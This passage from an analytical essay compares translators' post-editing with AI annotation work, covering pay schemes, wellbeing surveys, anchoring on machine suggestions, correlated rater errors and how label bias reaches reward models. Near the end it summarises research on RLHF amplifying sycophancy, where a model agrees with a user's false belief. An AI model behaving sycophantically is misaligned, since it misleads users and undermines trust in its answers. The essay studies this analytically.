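Agencies have a reasonable argument for some discount. If a draft makes a translator 66% faster and her rate stays the same, her hourly income rises by 66%, even though the agency supplied the draft. Agencies also face pressure from clients. In the 2025 European survey, half of the language companies said AI had directly hurt their business, because clients sent less work or pushed down post-editing prices.

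But at the break-even discount, the translator earns no more per hour by working faster, and the agency and its clients keep the entire saving. If the translator works 66% faster, a 20% discount would divide the saving more evenly, and the translator would earn a third more per hour.

The break-even calculation also treats an hour of post-editing as no harder than an hour of translation. Mark Rawson, a translator in Taiwan, told the Financial Times that checking a machine's draft thoroughly is two or three times harder, for half the pay. The professionals in the Ghent experiment were about evenly split on which task was more tiring, but a translator who shares Rawson's view would want more per hour for post-editing.

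More seriously, the formula works only if she can fill the time she saves with paid work. Suppose she translates 10,000 words a week at €0.10 and earns €1,000. If the agency sends her the same 10,000 words for post-editing at €0.06, she earns €600 in a shorter week. To get back to €1,000, she needs almost 16,700 words, and there may not be that much work. New translation projects on the major online freelance marketplaces fell by almost half in the two years after ChatGPT appeared, according to Online Labour Index data cited by the Financial Times.

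### Hourly and per-task pay for AI feedback

AI feedback workers are also paid by the hour or by the task, and the same job can pay better than one person's usual work and worse than another's. Of four journalists interviewed by the Reuters Institute, two earned more from AI work than from journalism: Darius Osborne, who labels data for Meta, and Khaleda Khan, who spent six months training xAI's chatbot, Grok. Both valued the steady income, though xAI then didn't renew Khan's contract.

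The other two said journalism usually paid better. Bettina Blass worked by the hour for a German start-up, writing rules for a tool that turns press releases into news articles. Bisma Farooq worked for Invisible Technologies in India, which paid her by the task, and she found competing for assignments exhausting. Four people are too few to show what annotators typically earn, but their accounts fit the Belgian and Swiss finding that hourly pay can still be low.

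Farooq's experience also points to unpaid time that a per-task rate leaves out. An annotator who earns $20 an hour while she has tasks, but spends two hours of a ten-hour day looking for them, earns $16 an hour over the whole day. Unpaid training also lowers her hourly pay.

### What each scheme predicts for labels

A flat fee per task probably encourages light checking, as a word rate does, and it may fit the work even less well because, unlike a word rate, it doesn't rise with the length of the text. An annotator paid the same fee for every comparison earns as much for two 50-word answers as for two 500-word answers, which take ten times as long just to read. The labels on long answers are therefore probably the least reliable, because skimming them saves the most time.

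Per-task pay should also make annotators more willing to accept a machine's suggestion when accepting takes one click and correcting takes several. Beck and colleagues found that workers rejected fewer suggested figures when they had to type in the correct one, and a flat fee per task gives people another reason to skip that step.

Paying for each error found or change made would push the other way, towards overcorrection. An annotator reviewing errors software has already marked would have a reason to keep doubtful marks. This would be particularly harmful if the software marks too much on purpose, as in Zouhar and colleagues' experiment.

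Hourly pay removes these temptations unless the company also limits the time per task. Suppose it pays $20 an hour but counts only ten minutes for each comparison. The annotator then earns $3.33 per comparison, however long she takes. If she takes fifteen minutes because she checks the facts, her real rate falls to $13.33 an hour, and she can restore it by skipping the checks. The advertised hourly rate is therefore not enough to predict how she will work. One also has to know whether she is paid after the tenth minute.

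Companies can also pay for quality, but they need a way to recognise it. A bonus for agreeing with other annotators is cheap to run, but it can backfire when everyone sees the same machine suggestion. In the earlier example, the machine is less accurate than either of the two annotators. If one annotator ignores the machine while her colleague keeps adopting 60% of its suggestions, the two agree 64% of the time. If the first annotator copies every suggestion instead, they agree 85% of the time, so the bonus would reward her for replacing her own judgment with the machine's less accurate one.

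Experiments can partly show how far annotators respond to such incentives. In 2009, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts reported two experiments with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. In one, workers put sets of pictures in order. Those who earned more per set completed more sets, but no more accurately. They also thought their work was worth more, so the higher rate didn't feel generous to them. In the other, workers solved word-search puzzles, and paying for each completed puzzle produced better work for less money than paying for each word found.

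Bonuses for accuracy have had mixed results. Beck and colleagues' small bonus for the best workers made no difference. In 2015, Chien-Ju Ho and colleagues reported experiments in which bonuses improved work on some tasks, including proofreading, but not on others. They concluded that a bonus works only if it is large enough to notice and more effort leads to better answers.

A post-editor who compares every sentence with the source will probably find more errors, and so will an annotator who looks up each claim in an answer. But a bonus wouldn't have taught Beck's workers emissions reporting rules during a ten-table task. A bonus probably couldn't improve a judgment of taste either, since the company has no correct answer to pay for.

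## Control, use of skill and wellbeing

Translators care about pay, but also about the rest of the job. A worker's welfare has at least six parts:

- Income security: whether she can count on enough work and money in the coming months.
- Health: how the work affects her body and mind.
- Control: how far she decides what she works on, when and how.
- Use of skill: whether the work needs what she knows.
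- Standing: whether clients and the public respect the work and know who does it.
- Social contact: whether she has colleagues to talk to.

One part of a translator's wellbeing can improve while another gets worse. Suppose a legal translator has busy months and empty ones, and an agency offers her thirty hours of post-editing every week. If she accepts, she worries less about the rent, but she spends her days on routine contracts that need little of her legal knowledge. If someone asked her only how satisfied she was, she might give the same answer before and after taking the work.

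*Love's labour's found?* (Penet, Walker and Lambert, 2026) reports a similar split among 216 UK freelance translators surveyed in October 2023. It sorts their written comments using a list of job qualities from Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions. Comments about working hours were mostly positive (74%), while those about earnings (80%) and future prospects (70%) were mostly negative. Comments about skills and the freedom to use them were almost evenly divided. Most of the translators still described their work as fulfilling.

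Written comments probably make working life look worse than it is, because people with a complaint have more to write. On the same survey's direct question about career progression, 50% of respondents were satisfied and 22% were dissatisfied.

### A survey of 381 British institute members

The Institute of Translation and Interpreting (ITI), a British professional association, supported a more detailed survey in August and September 2024. The results appeared in November 2025 as *Translators' Work-Related Quality of Life Survey Report 2025* (Sakamoto, Van Laar and colleagues, 2025). The researchers invited all 2,762 ITI members and analysed 381 responses, excluding those from the few people who worked only in-house. Respondents rated 60 statements, such as "I enjoy my work", on a five-point scale. In the table, 5 is the best score and 3 is neutral. The right-hand column gives scores from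 a 2019 study of 3,427 academics at nine UK universities.

| Measure | Translators | Academics |
|---|---|---|
| Working environment | 4.09 | 3.61 |
| Balance between home and work | 3.76 | 3.55 |
| Relations with clients and agencies (for academics, their employer) | 3.75 | 3.44 |
| General wellbeing | 3.52 | 3.44 |
| Freedom from stress | 3.35 | 3.11 |
| Control at work | 2.91 | 3.45 |
| Use of skills ("job fit") | 3.67 | – |
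| Attitude to translation technology | 3.58 | – |
| Professional network | 3.57 | – |
| Career success and sustainability | 2.85 | – |
| Usefulness of machine translation | 2.80 | – |
| Fairness of pay | 2.64 | – |
| Willingness to post-edit | 2.63 | – |
| Enjoyment of post-editing | 2.36 | – |

Translators scored lower than academics on only one of the six shared measures, control, and that gap was the widest of the six. The comparison is rough, because the researchers adapted the questions for translators and the two surveys were five years apart.

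Freelancers can have low control over their work even though they mostly work from home and set their own hours. They may have no say in whether a job arrives as a machine draft, or in what it pays. Sakamoto and colleagues suggest that freelancers lack the power to take part in decisions about how their work is arranged. Penet and colleagues' respondents ranked control over their own schedule first among ten professional priorities. Those who complained about working time mostly said that tight deadlines were taking this control away.

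The low score for enjoyment of post-editing should also be read with some care. A third of the respondents did no post-editing, and some of them may have refused it because they dislike it. People who post-edit every week might score it higher.

### What changes as post-editing takes up more of the job

Sakamoto and colleagues looked at which scores rose or fell with the share of post-editing in a translator's work. According to the body of their report, seven fell. In order, starting with the strongest link, they were:

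1. Use of skills
2. Relations with clients and agencies
3. Control at work
4. Overall quality of working life
5. Professional network
6. General wellbeing
7. Fairness of pay

Two scores rose: attitude to translation technology and the perceived usefulness of machine translation.

The report's summary gives a slightly different list. It lists overall work satisfaction, instead of overall quality of working life, among the scores that fell, and willingness to post-edit and enjoyment of post-editing as the two that rose. All of this could be true, since these are separate measures. But the recommendations also list the perceived usefulness of machine translation among the things that post-editing harms, which contradicts the body of the report.

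The report ranks the links without giving their size. With 381 respondents, a correlation of about 0.1 is statistically significant by the usual test but accounts for only 1% of the variation between people. Some of the links could therefore be weak, although Sakamoto and colleagues call the pattern alarming.

They also write that current post-editing practices are "negatively impacting" translators' working lives. A survey taken at one point in time can't establish this. Suppose a translator loses her best client and takes on post-editing to fill the gap. The survey would record a high share of post-editing and low wellbeing, although losing the client caused both. Of the 212 people who answered an open question about their working lives, 78 mentioned not having enough work.

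Reliance on agencies could produce a similar pattern. Respondents who worked more for direct clients reported more control, better relations with clients, stronger professional networks and fairer pay. They were also less willing to post-edit. If most post-editing comes from agencies, these four scores would fall as post-editing made up more of a translator's work, even if the task itself did no harm. Reliance on agencies explains less about the use of skills, which had the strongest link with post-editing but wasn't among the scores that rose with direct clients.

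The respondents weren't typical of the profession either. Only 18% of members responded, and their average age was 54. Translators start to become less willing to post-edit after about ten years in the profession, so the links might be weaker among younger translators.

### The same people rating different tasks

Asking the same people about several tasks is a better test of whether post-editing itself makes work less satisfying. *Beyond the assembly line* (Girletti, 2024) surveyed 85 salaried linguists in the language departments of Swiss companies. They rated translation without machine help, revision of human translations, and post-editing. The table shows their average agreement with each statement, on a scale of 1 to 5.

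| Statement | Translation | Revision | Post-editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task is creative | 4.47 | 3.63 | 3.22 |
| The task is stimulating | 4.49 | 3.71 | 3.20 |
| I make good use of my skills | 4.45 | 4.45 | 4.04 |
| I control the text's final quality | 4.28 | 3.90 | 3.90 |
| I feel I am creating a new text | 3.82 | 2.70 | 3.04 |

Post-editing seems to be less stimulating than translation and to use people's skills somewhat less. Differences between people can't explain these gaps, since everyone was asked about all three tasks. Pay probably can't either, because a salaried linguist earns the same whichever task she does.

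But much of the loss also appears when linguists revise a human translation. For creativity, the drop from translation to revision is about two-thirds as large as the drop from translation to post-editing. For stimulation, it is about 60% as large. Much of the loss may therefore come from not writing the text themselves, whether a person or a machine wrote the draft. The same would apply to annotators who edit or rate answers.

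Only 14 of the 85 linguists said they could decide which tasks to do each day, but 65 agreed that they made good use of their skills when post-editing. The survey ended in early 2022, and linguists might rate post-editing differently with today's drafts.

Payment can also limit freelancers' use of skill. Girletti cites a 2020 study by Álvarez-Vidal and colleagues in which freelancers rated their satisfaction with translation at 83 out of 100 and with post-editing at 56. The freelancers found post-editing tedious partly because they had to avoid extensive changes to keep it profitable.

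### Stable work, clear rates and staying in the profession

Sakamoto and colleagues recommend that agencies give freelancers a steady flow of work, involve them in arranging it, and urgently review how they pay for post-editing. They argue that experienced translators could "learn to like it" if conditions were good. They also advise translators to look for more direct clients. ITI adds in *Report reveals translator concerns over workload, pay and career sustainability* (2026) that translators with unclear rates and little control report lower wellbeing and are more likely to consider leaving.

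The evidence for this is suggestive at best. The survey report links control and fair pay to translators' plans to stay, but it doesn't compare post-editors whose rates are clear with those whose rates aren't. The Swiss linguists are a partial test because they had secure jobs. Of the 85 linguists, 77 found translation stimulating and 34 found post-editing stimulating. Another 20 didn't find post-editing stimulating, and the rest were neutral or gave no rating. Job security may therefore make post-editing acceptable to many people without making it as attractive as translation.

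Two-thirds of the ITI respondents intended to keep working as translators for at least five years. The scores most closely linked to this intention were career success, general wellbeing and control at work. Whether people enjoyed post-editing, or were willing to do it, made no clear difference.

But whether translators intend to stay is a poor measure of their wellbeing. A 54-year-old translator may stay because she loves the work or because she doubts that anyone else would hire her. Of the 30 who wrote that they were considering another career, 13 cited low rates or income and 10 cited a shortage of work. The alternatives they were considering included teaching, copywriting and working as a linguistic analyst for AI developers.

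In late 2025, Bowker and Rodrigues asked translators in Quebec whether they were thinking of leaving the profession because of AI. Of the 197 who answered, 29% said yes, 53% said no and the rest were undecided. The mood may have darkened since 2024, but the two surveys can't show a trend because their questions and countries differ. The most common attitude to AI among the Quebec translators was mixed feelings, at 44%.

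### Unclear rules and unused skills in AI data work

Researchers have asked AI data workers and translators about many of the same aspects of wellbeing, but on different scales. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports a survey of 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025, and longer interviews with 15 of them. AWU-CWA is a union that represents workers at Google's parent company and its contractors, and TechEquity is an advocacy organisation. They recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, which probably attracted people with grievances. Some respondents were content moderators or technical writers rather than annotators in the sense used here.

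Control was a problem for them too. Only 14% said that the standards for remaining in good standing were completely clear, and 31% had experienced a suspension, usually without pay. More than half of those with target times said the times were often too short to do the work accurately. One fact-checker, who has five minutes per task, said "I feel like a factory worker for knowledge."

Translators on digital platforms face similar management. *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* (2025), a research review, describes platforms that impose poorly paid post-editing jobs and try to automate how they assign and evaluate work. But established freelancers can refuse such jobs more easily than most annotators. The ITI respondents had an average of 20 years' experience and got about a third of their work from direct clients, whereas the American data workers had typically been with their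 employer for a year.

Complaining can be risky for data workers. SOMO, a Dutch organisation that researches multinational companies, cites media reports that in 2025 GlobalLogic dismissed people working on Google's AI models after they raised concerns about pay and conditions. In January 2026, workers in Dublin at Covalen, which provides AI training and other services for Meta, went on strike for union recognition and better terms.

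AWU-CWA and TechEquity found workers who were overqualified for some tasks and unprepared for others. One person with a doctorate said the company had recruited experts in specific areas of biology and then given them the same work as everyone else. But 83% of respondents said that, at least once a month, they received tasks they weren't adequately trained for.

Unused skills may also weaken. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) argues that freelancers build their skills mainly through paid work for clients, so they lose chances to learn when clients pay them to check AI output rather than produce work themselves. This is plausible for both translators and annotators, but neither the British nor the American survey followed people long enough to test it.

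### Training a possible replacement

Of the American respondents, 52% believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36% believed they were training it to replace their own. Tahlia Kirk, a technical writer at Accenture who works on Google projects, had thought her job was safe because the AI tool couldn't check all 400 style rules her team used. The rules were then reduced to around 200. In translation terms, this is a move from full towards light post-editing, and it shows that a tool can replace more of a person's work without improving if the requirements are reduced.

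Translators have a similar worry. *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* notes that platforms collect more and more data from translators to improve automation. People can suffer from uncertainty about their jobs even if they keep them, though neither group's fears show how many jobs will disappear.

More than 1,000 Kenyan data workers recently lost their jobs after Meta ended its contract with Sama, a Nairobi outsourcing company. WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) reports on a survey taken during the layoffs. Of the 57 respondents, nine in ten worried about their future, and six in ten found their work mentally exhausting. The small sample and the timing make these figures a poor guide to an ordinary month.

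Edwin Mwaura, who has labelled data in Kenya for eight years, told WageIndicator that employers in other fields don't value his experience. Translators who leave the profession at least have languages and writing skills that other employers recognise.

### Disturbing content and secret clients

Some harms in AI data work have no clear counterpart in the translation surveys. The most serious is repeated exposure to violent or abusive material. In the American survey, 70% of respondents said their employer had asked them to sign a consent form for sensitive content. Most could opt out or move to another project, but 11% said they would lose their job if they didn't sign. A worker at the contractor Telus described watching videos of people dying and of cats being tortured. The worker could opt out, but feared being left without tasks.

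Translators sometimes work on distressing texts, such as asylum claims or court evidence, and the ITI scales didn't cover this. Most translators see such texts only occasionally, but a data worker may spend whole days on them. Better pay or a more interesting task wouldn't remove the harm this does.

AFP (2025) reports that Anthropic requires its subcontractors to follow wellbeing rules for workers who handle sensitive content, and that OpenAI has rules on workplace safety. In the American survey, 62% of respondents said their employer offered no mental health support. But many of the people quoted in it work on Google products, so the survey isn't a test of Anthropic's or OpenAI's rules.

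Data workers also often don't know what their work is for. One told AWU-CWA and TechEquity about labelling satellite images without knowing what they were for. Translators sign confidentiality agreements too, but someone translating a medicine leaflet can see what it is, and can usually tell a new client that they translate for drug companies, even if they can't name them. One data worker said confidentiality agreements prevent people from giving details of their work on a CV.

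This secrecy worsens the low public standing that both groups share. Of Penet and colleagues' respondents, 40% thought the public saw translators as unimportant, and 6% thought it saw them as important or very important. *The Good Life?*, based on a survey of 209 UK freelancers and three focus groups, found strong professional pride but low public status and a weak sense of community. Data workers get even less recognition. *Ghostcrafting AI* (2025), an eight-month study of platform workers in Bangladesh, describes people whose contribution to AI systems remains hidden or anonymous.

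### Flexible hours and welcome automation

Many data workers nevertheless want to keep their jobs. The American respondents valued working from home and choosing their hours, especially those who were ill, disabled or caring for someone. A third of the respondents reported a disability. Some had made friends with colleagues they knew only online. One Telus worker said the job "could be perfect" if the company dealt with some of the problems. Pay attracts people too, including two of the journalists interviewed by the Reuters Institute. Joan Kinyua, president of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, told WageIndicator that people who work directly for Meta tend to earn well, unlike those who work for its contractors.

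Much like the British freelancers, these workers can choose their hours, but this doesn't give them control over how they do the task. A parent who can stop whenever her child wakes up may still have only five minutes to check an answer.

Some annotators also prefer correcting a machine's work to starting from nothing. Partnership on AI's *AI and Job Quality* draws on interviews with annotators in sub-Saharan Africa who used to outline objects in images and videos by hand, sometimes frame by frame. Their company then introduced software that completed the outlines and predicted them in later frames. A strong majority preferred using the software. They worked faster, with less tedious repetition, and some felt less tired at the end of a shift.

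They also found the work less challenging. When the software was wrong, many would rather have drawn the outline themselves than look for its mistakes. They had unusually good conditions, because they were testing the software for the company and had no strict targets, though they could still earn bonuses for speed and accuracy.

The difference from translators probably depends largely on which task the machine took over. Few people miss redrawing the same car in a hundred video frames, but many translators chose their profession because they like writing sentences. An annotator who used to write example answers and now edits a model's is closer to the translator, and more likely to miss the writing.

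## Whether findings about translators apply to annotators, and how workers' errors reach the model

The argument from translators to annotators has three premises:

1. People who start from a machine's draft or verdict judge differently from people who start without one.
2. The cause is the draft, the cost of correcting it or the way people are paid, and not something peculiar to translation.
3. Annotators face the same kind of draft, cost or pay.

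If all three premises are true, annotators' judgments should shift as translators' did. But they hold better for some annotation tasks than for others, and a shift matters only if the steps between an annotator's label and the trained model don't remove it.

### How well the premises hold up

There is good evidence that starting from a machine's draft or label changes people's judgments. Post-editors keep much of a draft's vocabulary, and people who see GPT-4's labels choose those labels far more often than people who don't see them.

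Showing that the cause isn't peculiar to translation requires experiments on people who aren't translators. The labelling experiments test the effect of the draft itself on such people. The best evidence on the effort of correcting is the randomised experiment by Beck and colleagues, whose workers rejected fewer figures when they had to type in the right one, though they were no less accurate overall. Beck and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Rastogi and colleagues in which anchoring grew when people had less time to decide.

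The evidence on pay is much weaker. Bonuses made no difference to Beck's workers and have had mixed results elsewhere. The idea that a flat fee leads to careless checking comes mostly from reasoning about incentives, for both translators and annotators.

Whether annotators face the same causes depends on the task. Someone who edits a model's answer or reviews AI-suggested labels clearly starts from a machine's work. But researchers have tested annotators directly on these tasks, so we have less need to argue from translators. The translation evidence is most useful for pay, long working days and job satisfaction, where there are few experiments on annotators. However, causes peculiar to translation are harder to rule out for these topics.

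### Four tasks that fit less neatly

An annotator who compares two answers from one model has no single draft to anchor her. She may not be pulled towards either answer, but she can only choose between them. If both answers to the pasta question say that water boils at a higher temperature in the mountains, she can choose the clearer one, but her label can't record that both are wrong.

The answer an annotator reads first could still influence which one she prefers. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 people on a graduate computer science course compare pairs of answers and, at a different time, rate the same answers one by one. The participants preferred the first answer in 43% of comparisons and the second in 37%. The answers that came first also got slightly higher ratings on their own, so Dsouza and Kovatchev attribute the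 gap to quality rather than position.

Comparing answers didn't produce clearly more reliable labels than rating them. Two annotators made the same choice 59% of the time when they compared pairs, and 54% of the time when the researchers inferred their choices from separate ratings. A single annotator's comparisons and ratings pointed to the same choice only 60% of the time, about as often as two annotators agreed on one of the tasks. Translation research offers little evidence on this, since post-editors rarely choose between two drafts.

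Someone who rates an answer without a source text may have nothing to check it against. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a person who rated the same exchange three times and gave it scores of 10, 50 and 100. In the exchange, the user wrote "Hello" and the chatbot offered to help.

The researchers examined 44 cases in which someone had given the same answer ratings at least 15 points apart. In 25, they judged that the content gave people no basis for a stable preference. They had chosen the cases for their inconsistency, so the figures don't show how common the problem is. Still, a translator who is unsure about the medicine leaflet can check the German. A machine's suggested score would probably more easily sway an annotator who has nothing similar to check, although Ghafouri and colleagues didn't test this.

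A mathematician checking a long proof is closer to the translator, because each step either follows from what came before or doesn't. Suppose line 12 proves a result for positive numbers and line 340 applies it to zero. Line 340 looks fine on its own, and as with the missing "not" in the leaflet, she will find the error only if she compares it with line 12.

Beck's workers missed most of the errors that required understanding the reporting rules. A mathematician checking a proof knows the rules of her field, so she should do better. But a proof can run to hundreds of pages, whereas each emissions table fitted on a screen. If the proof is in a language that software can check, she doesn't need to verify every step, though she still has to make sure that the formal statement means what its author intended.

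The translation evidence may be most useful for writing grading criteria. An expert who starts from an AI's list of criteria is post-editing it, and is likely to keep most of it. The policy specialists who started from GPT-4's list of topics stayed close to it.

An omission from grading criteria can also do more damage than one in a translation. Suppose the criteria for the pasta question include a clear explanation and a mention of air pressure, but not the fact that water boils at a *lower* temperature. Every grader who follows them, human or AI, could then give full marks to an answer that says "higher".

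### Training, source texts and colleagues

Professional translators usually have more training for their work than annotators do. Training helps people resist a bad suggestion if it gives them the knowledge to recognise it, but suggestions can still sway trained people. The policy specialists moved towards GPT-4's labels about as much as online workers did, and the professionals and students in Ghent post-edited in fairly similar ways. Annotators should therefore miss more errors that take special knowledge to spot, but may not be much more prone to anchoring in general.

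The lack of a fixed source text probably makes anchoring worse for annotators, but having several people judge each item might make it less harmful. A translated patient leaflet may have one post-editor and perhaps a reviser, and any error they miss reaches the patient. A preference label is used with thousands of others to train a model, which learns from the overall pattern, so the effect of an error depends partly on whether other labels contain the same one.

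### Why averaging leaves shared errors in place

Suppose an answer deserves 70 points. One annotator gives it 62 and another gives it 78, for unrelated reasons, so their average is 70. If a machine's suggestion also lowers everyone's score by ten points, the average falls to 60, and adding a hundred more annotators who have seen the suggestion won't bring it back to 70.

Errors can also be shared without all going in one direction. On one question, several annotators may follow the machine into a score that is too high, and on the next into one that is too low. Statisticians describe this with the correlation between two annotators' errors, r. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always match. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) includes a short derivation of how r affects an average. If one annotator's error has variance v, the average of n annotators has

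variance of the average = v × (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n

With unrelated errors, this is simply v ÷ n. Dividing v by the variance of the average gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent annotators who would produce an equally precise average:

effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

Five annotators with r = 0.5 count as 5 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7.

| Annotators | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 |
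|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 20 | 6.9 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 |

As the number of annotators grows, the effective sample size approaches 1 ÷ r. With r = 0.5, even a very large group of annotators counts as fewer than two independent ones. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cautions that the formula applies directly to the average of people's raw errors only if each person's errors vary by the same amount.

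In the earlier example of annotators who copy a machine, the annotators are right 80% of the time on their own, the machine is right 70% of the time, and each annotator adopts 60% of its suggestions. The copying raises r, the correlation between the annotators' errors, from 0 to about 0.39, so five annotators count as about 1.9 independent ones in a majority vote.

| Annotators voting | Majority right without suggestions | Majority right with suggestions |
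|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 74% |
| 5 | 94% | 75% |
| 101 | Almost 100% | 70% |

When annotators see the machine's suggestions, adding four more annotators raises accuracy by about one percentage point, but adding a hundred makes the majority's judgment less accurate than a single annotator's. When the machine is wrong, each annotator has only a 32% chance of being right (0.4 × 0.8), so a large majority almost always repeats the machine's error. The vote of 101 paid annotators is therefore about as accurate as the machine alone.

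### How correlated are real judgments?

Researchers haven't directly measured the correlation between the errors of people who make preference labels. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) provides an indirect comparison. Most of its tasks involved deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and it treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. Ten human labels counted as between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, depending on the dataset, so r was roughly 0.08 to 0.16 under the formula above.

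These estimates come from the overall share of people who chose each answer. They treat annotators as interchangeable, so they can't show whether people with the same supervisor or AI assistant make especially similar mistakes. Beck and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Fort and Sagot, who found that annotators made more systematic errors when they started from a machine's labels than when they didn't. This suggests that different annotators' errors would be more correlated when they start from a machine's labels.

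AI judges, which increasingly supply preference labels, shared more errors than people did. Kohli's panel of nine models was equivalent to only 2.2 to 2.5 independent judges on the same datasets. On one dataset, the panel's majority was right 72% of the time, but it would have been right about 94% of the time if the judges' errors had been independent. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Giving the more accurate judges more weight hardly helped.

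Other panels do somewhat better. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten models with downloadable weights were worth about 3.5 independent models. Asking one model repeatedly is worse. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings from the same model were worth between one and two independent ratings. So when ten AI judges all prefer the same answer, an annotator has much less reason to accept their verdict than she might think.

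### When people contradict themselves

Annotators can be inconsistent without distorting an average much. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated how harmful 150 prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues then searched this dataset for differently worded versions of the same request.

Two prompts asked how to look for security weaknesses in someone else's software. Of the people who rated both, 22% gave scores more than 30 points apart, but the average scores were 48 and 49. Two other prompts asked how to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. Of the people who rated both of those, 24% gave scores more than 30 points apart, and the averages were 80 and 65. People contradicted themselves about equally often on each pair, but their contradictions nearly cancelled out for the software prompts and mostly went the same way for the reactor prompts.

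Some of the reactor gap may be justified, because one version included the phrase "ignoring alarms", which people could reasonably see as more dangerous than the other version's wording. Ghafouri and colleagues, however, treat the two as equivalent.

They also report that the less consistent half of the annotators were more permissive, rating the prompts about 13 points less harmful on average. According to the paper's abstract, leaving out highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the prompts.

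An appendix suggests a smaller effect. The researchers repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and took a majority vote on whether the prompt scored above 50. Compared with drawing from all annotators, drawing from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, and drawing from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The headline figure of nearly one in five seems to add the two comparisons, since 17 and 11 together make 18.7% of the prompts. If so, leaving out the inconsistent annotators changed 11.3% of the verdicts, or about one in nine.

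It also isn't clear that the new verdicts were better. The researchers measured inconsistency by how much a person's ratings varied within a theme, compared with random selections of that person's ratings. But prompts on one theme can differ greatly in harm. An annotator who gives 5 to a question about where a bank's chief executive studied, and 70 to a request for schoolchildren's personal details, may be rating carefully. If both prompts fell under privacy, she would count as less consistent by this measure than someone who gave every privacy prompt 60. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering people this way would improve a reward model.

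### What a small bias does in training

A shared bias in preference labels enters the reward model through the scores. The formula that compares an edited answer with its original works for any two answers, A and B, and is called the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the scores are equal, each answer should win half the time. The formula assumes that an answer's score doesn't depend on who judges it or when.

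Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that the score may also depend on the annotator's state, including her emotions and attention while she works. If s is that state, the formula becomes

P(A beats B in state s) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A in state s − score of B in state s))

The preference data don't include the annotator's state s, so the reward model learns from an average over all the states annotators were in. If a share f of the labels comes from people in an altered state, and that state changes the probability by d, the average changes by f × d.

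Suppose a fifth of the labels come from tired annotators who have stopped looking up facts, which makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose a fluent but false answer. Across all labels, the false answer's win rate then rises by 0.2 × 0.15, or three percentage points. If it would otherwise have won 50% of the time, it now wins 53%, which corresponds to a score advantage of 0.12.

Averaging the labels does not remove this shift, even if the annotators' states are unrelated. If people who work together are also in similar states, their labels contain less independent information. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give the example of 1,000 annotators in groups of 200. With a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they provide about as much information as 48 independent annotators.

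These numbers are illustrative. The paper offers a hypothesis and an audit plan, not a measured effect. It focuses on distress, which it suggests could make annotators favour answers that offer immediate comfort over ones that move on to practical help. The audit would give models 200 prompts, some about trauma or loneliness and some neutral, and measure how the answers differ. But even if the models were unusually comforting when users were upset, this wouldn't show that distressed annotators had caused it. Showing that would require records of the annotators' work, or an experiment that changed their conditions.

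Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse how training can enlarge a bias once the reward model has learned it. Their subject is sycophancy, here meaning a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely but also penalises the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. In the simplest case, where all agreeing answers have one score and all correcting answers have another, the result is

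new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(score advantage of agreeing ÷ strength of the penalty)

Suppose a user writes that water boils at a higher temperature in the mountains. The original model agrees a fifth of the time, so the odds are 1 to 4. If agreeing has a score advantage of 0.12 and the penalty's strength is 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of e^1.2, or 3.3, and the trained model agrees 45% of the time. With a penalty strength of 1, it would agree only 22% of the time. The effect of a three-point bias in the labels therefore depends on the penalty's strength, which the annotators know nothing about.

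Training also has little to amplify if the original model almost never agrees with the false belief. And a few strong preferences can outweigh many weak ones. Suppose agreeing answers win 60% of the time in nine comparisons but only 1% of the time in a tenth, because agreeing there would be dangerous. Bradley–Terry training uses the logarithm of the odds, which averages slightly below zero across the ten. The reward model would then favour correcting the user on average, although annotators mildly preferred agreement in nine of the ten.

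Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models on questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each question they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing responses scored higher on average.

They then had a model generate several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made sycophancy more common where agreement had scored higher than correction, and less common where correction had scored higher.

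This supports their account of how a reward model's bias changes behaviour, but it doesn't show where the bias came from, because they didn't study the annotators whose labels trained the reward models. They also assume unlimited preference data and ideal training in their mathematics. When a reward comes from software that tests a program or checks a proof, annotators' preferences don't affect it in this way, and a bias would point to a fault in the test.

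### What the developer wants the labels for

The same anchoring can be harmless in one project and serious in another. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators: extension, evidence and authority.

In the extension role, annotators apply the developers' preferences to cases the developers have no time to judge. Coyne gives the example of whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral. If an AI suggestion pushes annotators towards "excited" and the developers want "neutral", the developers can label a sample themselves, notice the difference and overrule the annotators. A suggestion that reflects the developers' wishes could even improve the labels.

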